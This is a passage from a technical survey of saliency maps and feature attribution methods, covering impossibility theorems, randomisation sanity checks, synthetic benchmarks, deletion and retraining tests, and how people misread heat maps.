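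This claim is stronger than the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues because it places the failure in the neighbourhood the user asked about. Their theorem guarantees only that an explanation fails in some neighbourhood.

The same limit applies to two common tasks. One is recourse, in which a person wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would get them a better decision. The other is checking whether a model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

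The theorem does not strictly apply to the cancer trials, because its proof needs a feature with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies an eligibility rule or does not. But a rule with a Shapley value of zero can still have an effect, because the value is an average in which opposite effects can cancel. Suppose there are two rules, and the first raises the hazard ratio by 0.1 on its own but lowers it by 0.1 when the second is already in force. The first rule's Shapley value is the average of these two effects, which is zero.

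### Why the gradient passes a local test

The gradient is not a complete attribution method, so the theorem does not apply to it, and in the table it separates the flat models from the steep ones. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough movements, the gradient can perfectly distinguish features whose movements change the output by more than a chosen amount from features whose movements change it by less than half that amount. This follows almost directly from the definition of a derivative. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail the same test however small the movements are, because their scores depend on the output at a distant baseline.

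The proof for the gradient uses a movement whose size depends on the model. If the size is fixed before the model is chosen, the model can be flat at the input and steep just beside it. The result is therefore compatible with Günther and colleagues' proof that gradients can be uninformative.

Worst-case failures would matter less if they were rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues considered the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ follows a standard normal distribution, and asked how often the score at $x = 1$ has a different sign from the gradient. The gradient is $na - 1$, which is positive when $a > 1/n$. For a baseline with a mean of zero, the score is $a(1 - m) - 1$, where $m$ is the average of $X^n$ over the baseline. They took $m$ to be between one half and 1, so the score is positive only if $a$ exceeds $1/(1-m)$, which is more than 2. The signs therefore disagree whenever $a$ is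 between 0.5 and 2, which makes them disagree at least about 29% of the time. For example, with $n = 2$, $a = 1$ and a baseline split equally between −0.8 and 0.8, the score is −0.64 even though raising $x$ raises the output.

The proof of the published bound, "at least a quarter", assumes that the baseline's mean is zero, but the stated result omits this condition. With $n = 2$ and a baseline of the single value 0.8, the signs disagree only when $a$ is between 0.50 and 0.56, about 2% of the time. Tables often meet the condition because analysts commonly shift each column to have a mean of zero, but pixel values between 0 and 1 do not meet it.

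### Trained networks

The theorems leave open whether trained networks have enough structure to avoid these failures, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five of the datasets were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three were sets of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, and the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10.

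For each network, they took 20 test examples, moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. They used these outputs to determine whether raising the feature produces a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output varies more than it does for 80% of other cases. They then tried to answer both questions from the attribution scores alone, using 40 different thresholds.

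SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally did better with a baseline of each feature's minimum value than with a baseline of zeros, but a user could not have known this in advance. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

The image result is weaker evidence about saliency maps than it may seem. People read a map by its regions, but the researchers treated every pixel as a separate feature and tested a sample of ten pixels. Moving one pixel by a tenth of its range usually barely changes a network's output, and a method could rank such small effects badly but still show correctly that a classifier relies on the grass. An appendix extends the theorem to groups of features, but the experiments do not test groups.

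### Useful advice and stable advice

Someone a model has rejected may want to know what to change. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that no single attribution method can always give useful advice about this and also be robust. The proof does not assume completeness or linearity, so it also applies to methods not yet invented.

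The requirement for usefulness is weak. Suppose a person can change their features by a total distance of at most $\delta$ and wants the output to improve by at least $\tau$. If any changes within that distance achieve this, the scores, read as a direction, must point towards one of them, and the size of the scores is irrelevant. If none do, the scores can be anything. Robustness means that the scores vary continuously with the input, so that two nearly identical people do not receive very different advice.

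The conflict already arises for $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose a person can move by 1 and wants to raise the output by 0.5. Anyone below −0.25 has to move left, anyone above 0.25 has to move right, and anyone in between can move either way. The score must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25, so a continuous score must be zero somewhere in between. At that point it gives no direction, although either direction would work. SmoothGrad's score for this function is $2x$, so it fails the person at $x = 0$.

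Counterfactual explanations avoid this gap by finding the nearest input that gets the desired result, but a small change in the starting input can reverse their advice. For example, if a model rejects everyone inside a circle, two people on opposite sides of the centre are told to move in opposite directions, however close together they are.

Fokkema and colleagues also showed the problem in saliency maps, using a model that accepts a photograph if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background is large enough. When the two averages are equal, either darkening or brightening the background would help get the photograph accepted, but the gradient is zero at every pixel. For one such rejected photograph, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and LIME with its automatic patches all gave blank maps. SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative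 score, and LIME with the person and the background as its only two patches gave every pixel the same large positive score. None of these maps would have helped the user, because brightening every pixel equally does not alter the contrast.

The conflict does not arise for linear models that sort people into accepted and rejected, or more generally for any model whose accepted inputs form a convex region, because everyone then has exactly one nearest accepted point. Few realistic models are that simple. Reporting all the directions that would work, instead of a single set of scores, also avoids the conflict.

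When recourse and robustness conflict, Fokkema and colleagues favor recourse, which seems right for someone applying for a loan. The smallest change that would get an application approved may differ between two similar applicants, and in that case giving them very different advice is correct. Robustness is harder to give up for a user who treats the scores as a general description of the model, because if the maps for two almost identical photographs differ greatly, either map is difficult to rely on.

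### What the theorems leave open

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a method can satisfy completeness and linearity and still be useless for predicting the effect of a small change. Model A's score of 1, for example, is correct as a comparison between the output at 0.8 and the output at 0. Later papers have sometimes overstated these theorems. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) says that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity to be incompatible, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, similarly describes the theorem as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. The survey also proposes a checklist of ten things to report with any set of scores, including the baseline, which would at least let readers see which outputs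 are being compared.

The theorem also covers a whole class of models, so a user who knows more about the particular model may be able to infer more, as with the gradient of a linear model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) find the same pattern for decision trees in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but can become informative if the user knows a limit on the length of that series.

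Knowing a limit on how steep the model can be does not make SHAP scores enough to answer the question, because the constant model and model B have the same score and neither is ever steeper than 5. With such a limit, we can answer the question by running the model at enough points near the input, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that requiring completeness is too restrictive, and keeps only linearity. Its method starts from indicator functions, which are 1 inside some region and 0 outside it, because the right attribution for these seems clear. Sums of indicator functions can approximate any continuous model on a bounded range of inputs, so adding up their attributions gives scores for the whole model. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof does not apply to these scores, because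 without completeness the scores are no longer determined by the model's outputs at the input and the baseline. That removes one reason to distrust the scores, but it does not show that they predict the effect of changing a feature.

Caraker and colleagues' own theorem concerns retraining. Income and debt-to-income ratio, for instance, are strongly correlated among loan applicants, so a model may rely mainly on either. If retraining with a different random seed produces a model that relies mainly on the other feature, a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or show the two features as tied. Caraker and colleagues, three independent researchers, report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

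They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but the central proof is only four lines long and hard to dispute. Its practical meaning is less clear, because when the ranking of features changes from one model to another, each ranking may be correct for its own model. They propose averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between features that the average cannot separate. But the average describes the group of models, and a bank that uses only one of them would still have to explain that model's decisions.

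## Do saliency maps follow what the network computes, and how is that tested?

Theorems about attribution scores describe what can go wrong for some model in a large class. Researchers need experiments to learn how saliency methods behave on the networks people train. They can destroy what a network has learned and check whether its maps change, build a network or dataset for which they know part of the right answer, or remove the highlighted pixels and measure how the network's score changes.

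### Scrambling the weights and the labels

A map that explains a trained network should look different for a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this modest requirement into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The weight test began with Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers computed its saliency maps, replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers, and computed the maps again. They repeated this block by block toward the input until, after 17 steps, no learned weights remained. They did the same with smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing. They compared each new map with the original using several measures, including rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are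 unrelated.

The label test involved shuffling the labels of the training images and training a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. Such a network has only memorised arbitrary labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If its map for a digit matches the map from a properly trained network, the map can't explain how images relate to labels.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In the 2018 experiments, neither method's maps changed noticeably as the researchers randomized the network's weights. The researchers issued a correction in 2020 for a bug in the guided backpropagation experiments but kept their conclusions.

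Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In its maps of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after the researchers randomized the weights in several blocks, and the rank correlation stayed high if they ignored the signs of the scores. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The scores had changed a great deal, but a person looking at the map would not have noticed. Whether the method passes the test depends on whether signs are included, and a later study that compared signed maps found that it passes.

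The bird stays visible in the map because Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline. With a black baseline, a white digit on black also stays visible whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the effect by multiplying images by random numbers instead of gradients, and the structure of the image still dominated the result. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that this multiplication leads to similar maps regardless of the model's parameters, but they warn that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

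### Why guided backpropagation resembles an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no model or training data, yet its output for ImageNet photographs closely resembled some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation.

Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance with a network so small that they could write out its gradient. It slides one filter $w$, a grid of 3 by 3 weights, across the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is

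$$\frac{\partial\, l(x)}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\; w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 if the ReLU at that position is active and 0 if it is not. The brightness of the image affects this gradient only by switching the nine nearest ReLUs on or off. In an evenly lit region, they are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge some of them switch, and the gradient changes.

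A single row of pixels shows this. Suppose the row has four dark pixels of 0.1 followed by four bright ones of 0.9, and the filter has weights −1, 3 and −1. The filter's response is positive everywhere except at the last dark pixel, where it is $-0.1 + 0.3 - 0.9 = -0.7$, so only that ReLU is off. Ignoring the two ends of the row, the gradient is 1 in the flat parts and 2, −2 and 2 at the three pixels around the edge. A heat map of the absolute values would show a bright line at the edge, although the filter was never trained.

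This derivation covers the plain gradient, which turns into speckle in a deep network with random weights. Guided backpropagation keeps the edges because it blocks negative signals at every ReLU. In ordinary backpropagation, scrambled upper layers send down positive and negative signals that largely cancel. With the negative ones blocked, each low-level filter that responds to the image adds its pattern to the map with a positive weight, so the map roughly reproduces the image. Nie and colleagues similarly concluded in a 2018 theoretical paper that guided backpropagation partly recovers the input.

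*Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation* (2020) finds the same weakness in other methods that send only positive signals back. It also shows that these methods' maps are not sensitive to the class, so the maps for "sheep" and "tractor" in the same photograph could look much the same.

### Is a map that changes a better map?

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the weight test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy. Researchers still use it to check new methods, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to detectors. Passing the weight test cannot show that a map highlights what the model uses, because a map can change completely when the weights change and be wrong both before and after. Some researchers still draw that conclusion. For example, *Disentangling Visual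 Transformers* (2025) reports that its new model's maps change when the weights do, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, prove that pure noise does extremely well. One of the standard measures of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$, called SSIM, contains the factor

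$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a small constant. If a method produces random speckle, its covariance with any other map is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as a perfect pass. Gradients in ReLU networks statistically resemble noise. The gradient's good result may therefore come partly from its speckle, and the test cannot separate this from real sensitivity to the model.

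A small change can also make a failing method pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient-times-input, which is close to Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, by using the gradients for all the labels instead of only the chosen one and by setting some pixels to zero. The modified method passes, but the paper says only that the change "possibly" improves the maps.

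A map that stays the same after a network's upper layers are scrambled can still be faithful. Binder and colleagues write a half-scrambled network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part, which keeps its learned weights, and $g$ is the scrambled upper part. If $\phi$ does not depend on a pixel, neither does $f$, whatever $g$ does, so a faithful map must mark that pixel as irrelevant before and after scrambling. They replaced the upper layers' weights in a standard network with five different sets of random weights and explained the output with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. The outline of a fish stayed prominent in the maps, while a lake and an area of grass stayed irrelevant.

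In networks with skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer, scrambling that layer may not change the output much. Binder and colleagues found that the 1,000 class scores of one such network still correlated with the original scores after scrambling. A faithful saliency map of that network should therefore stay similar too.

This defence weakens as the scrambling reaches the lower layers. After the last step, no learned part $\phi$ remains to explain why the map looks the same. The two networks then share only the image and the architecture (how the designers arranged the layers).

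Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, have an objection that applies even then. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing there, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and a correct method would highlight it for both. They argue that the choice of task confounds the comparison, because it determines both what the network learns and which images people test it on. Their remedy is to average the effect of training over several tasks $t$ that the image could belong to:

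$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the map from a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ is the map from a random network.

They erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. For a complete digit, this network's guided backpropagation map looked clearly different from the random network's. In another experiment, they put two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for this network, but both photographs for a random network and for one without the extra training. By this standard, guided backpropagation passes, as the gradient does.

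Yona and Greenfeld argue mainly from example maps, which readers have to judge by eye, but the examples are enough to refute the general claim that guided backpropagation does not depend on the model. They do not show that the method is safe to use on ordinary photographs, where a user cannot tell whether a crisp outline reflects the network or only the picture. Yona and Greenfeld also concede that if nearly every method passes once the task is well chosen, the test no longer helps anyone choose between methods.

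### Networks that cannot see part of the image

Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests, but Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) show in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* that it can highlight pixels that have no influence on the output. Grad-CAM belongs to the class activation map (CAM) family of methods.

They modified a standard classifier whose last feature maps are grids of 14 by 14 cells. They kept the next layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of cells at zero throughout training. Each remaining cell draws on a wide patch of the photograph, so most of the image can still affect the network's output. Only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, have no effect on it. The network still classified images reasonably well, with the correct class among its top five predictions for 87.0% of ImageNet test images, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

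The researchers then made 100 pictures by joining the top of one animal photograph to the bottom of another from the same class, so that the invisible strip contained an animal too. They used an image generator to make 100 more natural pictures with one animal on top of another. For each map $\Lambda$ they measured

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{strip}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

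the square root of the share of the map's squared values that lies in the strip. A correct map scores 0. A map that coloured the whole picture evenly would score 0.49.

Grad-CAM averaged 0.227 on the joined photographs and 0.216 on the generated pictures. Four of its variants averaged between 0.185 and 0.288, and another, EigenCAM, did worse than an evenly coloured map, at 0.517 and 0.558. A score of 0.227 means that only about 5% of the squared heat is in the strip. Any heat there is wrong, though, and HiResCAM was the only method in the comparison that had none.

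The error occurs because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradient over all cells. Suppose a feature map responds to fur and has two cells, one covering the upper animal and one the lower, both with an activation of 1. The network uses the upper cell, where the gradient is 0.8, and ignores the lower one, where it is 0. The average is 0.4, so Grad-CAM assigns $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$ to each animal. HiResCAM multiplies each cell's activation by that cell's gradient, which gives 0.8 for the upper animal and 0 for the lower one.

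Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a version of this for a small untrained network that cannot use the lower half of its feature maps. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image is not black, including in the lower half.

Few real networks have a strip of the image that cannot affect their output, but a milder form of the error can occur whenever later layers treat parts of the grid differently, because a single weight per feature map cannot represent those differences. Many newer networks average each feature map before a single final layer. The gradient is then the same in every cell of a given feature map, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps and this error does not occur.

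The test also can't show that a map is right. Heat in the invisible strip is certainly wrong, but a map without it can still be wrong elsewhere. A program that put a red spot at the top of every photograph, without using the network or the picture, would get a perfect score.

### Images for which researchers know the right answer

To test the rest of the map, researchers need to know what the network uses in the part of the image that can affect its output, which may not be what a person would expect.

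Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, created images simple enough to control what a network learns from them. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image may contain one letter (A or B), a box of 10 by 10 pixels and a box of 4 by 4, all in random positions, which makes 12 possible combinations. The researchers chose a rule, labelled the images by it and trained a network. They then checked that the network was almost perfectly accurate on new images of every combination, including pairs that differed in only one object. A network that passes this check must be following the rule, at least on these images.

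They used seven rules. In the two simple ones, only one object matters, either the large box or the letter. The other five involve several objects. Under one, the answer is 1 only if both boxes are present. Under another, the small box decides the answer if the large box is present, and the letter decides it otherwise.

The main score is the share of a map's total attribution that falls on the relevant objects, and the researchers count a map as successful if this share is more than half. For the simple rules, most of the tested methods passed on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and an older, related method did not. The share fell as more irrelevant objects appeared in the image, even though the rule stayed the same. Only one version of DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity with its activity on a baseline, succeeded for every combination under both simple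 rules.

For the complex rules, the average share was mostly below one half, and for some methods the irrelevant objects received about as much attribution as the relevant ones. A method succeeded for every combination under a complex rule in only one case. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object in every image, so a user could not have told from its maps which of the seven rules a network followed. Results also declined from simple to complex rules in larger networks. When the researchers replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results were far below the threshold, even for the simple rules.

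Kim and colleagues suggest that their results are roughly an upper bound on what to expect from real photographs. That seems plausible as far as clutter is concerned, but their standard of correctness is debatable for the complex rules. Under one rule, the small box decides the answer if the large box is present, and the letter decides otherwise. If an image contains an A and the large box, the answer is 0 because the small box is missing, and the benchmark requires the map to highlight the large box. But if the large box were removed, the A would decide and the answer would still be 0. A method that correctly measured the effect of removing the large box would therefore give it a score of zero and fail the test. Some methods may have failed because they measure something different from what the benchmark tests, not because they are wrong, just as the methods disagreed about the sheep detector.

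*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) modifies real images by adding a mark that predicts the label. A network might still ignore the mark, because it could reach high accuracy from the original content. The researchers therefore also reassign labels to weaken their connection with that content. For example, if they reassigned two labels by coin toss, the original content alone would give 50% accuracy, so a network that reached 95% on new images would have to be using the mark.

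Each modification changes only part of the image, which the researchers call its effective region, so they know where a correct map should have high scores. If marks can appear in several places, the effective region includes all of them, even those left unchanged in a given image, because a network can validly base its decision on the absence of a mark, and a map that highlights the empty spot would then be right. The design has the advantage of using real images, but Kim and colleagues point out that it tests reliance on a single artificial feature, whereas SMERF also covers interactions between features.

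Both designs infer what a trained network uses from its accuracy, which leaves some doubt. *AttributionLab* (2023) removes this doubt with a fully synthetic setting. But its network is less like the ones people want to explain, and the paper acknowledges that the setting may appear primitive beside real datasets and the networks trained on them.

### Removing what the map highlights

Removal tests don't require a known answer, so they work on any network and any image. If a map correctly identifies the pixels that matter, removing them should quickly lower the network's score.

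A deletion test blanks out patches of the image, starting with the most important on the map, and records the network's confidence after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and a smaller area is better. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most important patches first, so a larger area is better.

The sheep detector from the first section shows what the curves measure. Its score for the meadow photograph is $\max(0.9, 1.0)$, with 0.9 for the animal and 1.0 for the grass. Deleting the grass first takes the score from 1.0 to 0.9 and then to 0. If straight lines join the points, and each deletion covers half the horizontal axis, the area is

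$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1.0 + 0.9}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.9 + 0}{2} = 0.70$$

Deleting the animal first gives the scores 1.0, 1.0 and 0, with an area of 0.75, so deleting the grass first is the better order. All five methods in the earlier table rank the grass above the animal, and all five get 0.70, even though their scores for the animal range from 0 to 0.45. The result of a deletion test depends only on the order of the patches, not on the sizes of their scores.

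The larger problem is choosing what to put in place of a deleted patch. A photograph covered with black squares is unlike any image in the network's training data. The network's confidence may fall for that reason alone, and the curve cannot distinguish this from a drop caused by losing the evidence.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes the steps and applies them to a new kind of map. Researchers remove the pixels ranked most important by the maps, say the top 30%, from every training image. They then train a new classifier on what is left, so that the network being tested has been trained on images with blanked pixels. They repeat this with larger shares. If the maps identify the pixels that matter, the new classifiers should become much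 less accurate. In the original ROAR experiments, several attribution methods did little better than a random choice of pixels.

However, ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks, while the map is supposed to explain the original one. Suppose a classifier recognises sheep entirely by the grass, and a faithful map highlights the grass. With the grass removed, a new classifier will learn to use the animal and may be just as accurate. The map would then score poorly on ROAR even though it was right about the original network. The test shows whether the removed pixels held information available nowhere else in the image.

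The blanked area can also reveal information. If a map closely follows the outline of a sheep, blanking the highlighted pixels leaves a sheep-shaped hole, which the new classifier can learn to recognise. Later work showed that filling removed pixels with a fixed value can distort the results, and the ROAD method uses replacements that look more like ordinary image content.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much these choices matter for a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They kept 116 of the dataset's 1,022 single-breast scans for testing. The network is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and uses attention weights to combine information from them. This allows another kind of deletion, attention masking, which leaves a patch out of the calculation without replacing it. They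 compared masking with filling the patch with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan. Their black and white values were outside the range of any test image.

The table gives the area under the deletion curve for some of the methods; lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout follows the attention weights through the layers and uses gradients to relate them to one class. Grad-SAM does the same in a simpler way.

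| Order of deletion | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beats a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. This is probably because extreme values disrupt the prediction wherever they appear, so confidence collapses whatever the order. With attention masking, the best methods beat a random order by 0.176. A hospital that tested only with black patches could have concluded that none of the maps were useful.

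Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods depends on the replacement. Their figures support a weaker version of that claim, since the same two methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, lead in every column and differ by at most 0.010, well within the margin of error. Their order also depends on the test. Grad-CAM scored better on insertion, 0.637 against 0.621, but Gradient Attention Rollout was ahead when the researchers counted only the first 30% of deletions.

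Whether a map was specific to one class made a larger difference. Plain attention maps are the same for every class, which puts them at a disadvantage when the test tracks confidence in one class. To remove this advantage from the gradient-based maps, the researchers averaged each one over all the classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, compared with 0.407 for the last layer's attention weights, so part of its earlier lead had come from class information. However, the averaging was a simple method the researchers devised themselves, and another way of removing class information might have worsened Grad-CAM's score less.

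The network was right about only 57% of the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues rightly argue that an explanation should be faithful to a poor model too, but they acknowledge that the ranking might differ for a stronger model.

These results also make the other tests harder to interpret. HiResCAM, the only method that never highlighted the invisible strip, does clearly worse than Grad-CAM here, although on a very different network. In a test that replaced patches with a blurred copy of the image, Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the order in the randomisation tests. They took this as a reason to doubt the randomisation tests, but it could equally be a reason to doubt the blurring test, since both kinds of test can give the wrong map a high score, though in different ways.

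### Can a test certify a single map?

Most of these results are averages, but a doctor or an engineer usually has one map for one prediction. In SMERF, a method could exceed the threshold on average and still highlight the wrong object for particular combinations. Users can't tell which combination applies without knowing the rule the network follows, which is what the map was meant to reveal. Grad-CAM's score of 0.227 for the invisible strip also had a spread of 0.134 between images, so some of its maps were nearly clean and others were much worse. A good record on other networks is even weaker evidence, because people can deliberately train a model so that its explanations are misleading.

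By contrast, an analyst can run a removal test on the exact image and network in question. For the meadow photograph, the test shows that the score falls from 1.0 to 0.9 without the grass. This result covers only one region and one kind of replacement. The test does not show whether the map is right about other regions, or about combinations of regions that the analyst has not removed together. With only 20 patches, there are more than a million such combinations.

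## Why do people see more in a saliency map than it shows?

Even a perfectly faithful saliency map shows only where in a picture the evidence was, not what the network did with it. Rudin illustrates this with two heat maps of one photograph, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look nearly the same, but someone who saw only the husky map would probably think that the network had recognised the dog.

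Both maps could be correct. A classifier computes all its class scores from the same pixels, so one region can affect several of them in different ways. For example, two sheep detectors could have the scores $a + g$ and $a - g$, where $a$ and $g$ again stand for the animal and the grass. Grass makes the first detector more likely to report a sheep and the second less likely. A gradient map that drops the sign, as the earliest ones did, is the same for both detectors. A signed map would distinguish them but still would not show whether the grass matters for its colour or its texture.

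Rudin also criticises researchers for printing only the map for the correct class. If a method gives similar maps for every class, perhaps because it mainly follows edges, it will give a sensible-looking map for the correct class even when the network is always wrong. Readers then gain unwarranted confidence in both the method and the network. Drawing a second map for an absurd class such as "flute" takes little effort and would reveal the problem.

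### How readers supply the missing reason

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, show a photograph in which a network correctly finds a train. The saliency map highlights lines below the train, and the researchers suggest that the network may have learned to recognise trains by their rails. But the map marks only edges, and the viewer supplies the idea of a rail. A network that responds to any long parallel lines could produce the same map, and it might also find a train in a photograph of a fence. The researchers call their reading only a possible interpretation, but a hurried user may forget that there are others.

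Highlighting can be persuasive in itself. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a study by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake reviews with a model's help. Highlighted words increased their trust in the model's predictions even when the highlights were random.

People easily mistake highlights on the right object for proof that the network reasoned sensibly. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, found that heat maps often highlight the main object whether the classifier is right or wrong. They also altered photographs of dogs so that the classifier named the wrong breed. Adding a heat map tended to make people accept the wrong answer, because the map usually covered a broad part of the dog's body without picking out a feature that distinguishes the breeds.

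This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence because it fits what one already believes. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) warns that this bias often affects how researchers evaluate saliency maps, so the paper tests the methods on small logic problems for which the possible reasons are known.

### "Why husky?" can mean three different things

Some misreadings happen because the map was made to answer a different question from the one the user has in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts these questions by reference frame and level of detail. "Why husky?" and "why husky and not shih-tzu?" differ in reference frame, while "why husky?" and "why dog?" differ in level of detail.

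A classifier with two features can show how much this matters. Let $d$ stand for the general shape of a dog and $m$ for the markings of a husky's coat, and suppose both equal 1 in the photograph. The scores are

$$S_{\text{husky}} = 3d + m, \qquad S_{\text{shih-tzu}} = 3d - m$$

| Question | Quantity to explain | Dog shape | Coat markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why husky? | $S_{\text{husky}}$ | 3 | 1 |
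| Why husky and not shih-tzu? | $S_{\text{husky}} - S_{\text{shih-tzu}}$ | 0 | 2 |
| Why dog? | average of the two scores | 3 | 0 |

The shape of the dog contributes most to the husky score, but it doesn't help the classifier choose between a husky and a shih-tzu. A user who wants to know how the classifier tells the two breeds apart, but gets a map of what contributes to the husky score, will look mainly at the wrong feature.

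The software may settle the question without telling the user. If a classifier has only these two classes, its probability for "husky" is usually

$$p_{\text{husky}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_{\text{husky}} - S_{\text{shih-tzu}})}}$$

which depends only on the difference between the scores. A map of the score therefore answers "why husky?", and a map of the probability answers "why husky and not shih-tzu?" With a thousand classes, the probability compares "husky" with all the others at once. Grad-CAM explains a score, whereas the occlusion maps of Zeiler and Fergus explain a probability, so the two can disagree for this reason alone.

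The usual deletion test tracks the model's confidence in a single class, so it can't check an answer to the comparative question. To check one, Elisha and colleagues propose removing the pixels that supposedly favour "husky" over "shih-tzu" and recording the probability of "shih-tzu" minus that of "husky" after each step. If the map is right, this difference should rise quickly.

### Does a good map agree with a human outline?

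Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* says heat maps are attractive partly because doctors might use them to check whether a model relies on the same part of a scan as they do. This is reasonable if the map is faithful, because a disagreement could then reveal that the model relies on something irrelevant. But researchers often reverse the argument and treat agreement with the doctor as evidence that the map or the model is sound. *LMeRAN*, a paper about a chest X-ray classifier, compares its heat maps with outlines of the disease and says that this "further confirms the validity and reliability" of what the network has learned.

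The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions $A$ and $B$ share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a sheep fills 20 of the 100 squares in a photograph. If a classifier relies entirely on the grass, a faithful map shares no squares with the sheep, so its IoU is 0. A program that outlines the animal without using the classifier scores 1. Even a classifier that recognises sheep properly may need only the face. If the face fills 4 squares, a faithful map scores 4/20, or 0.2.

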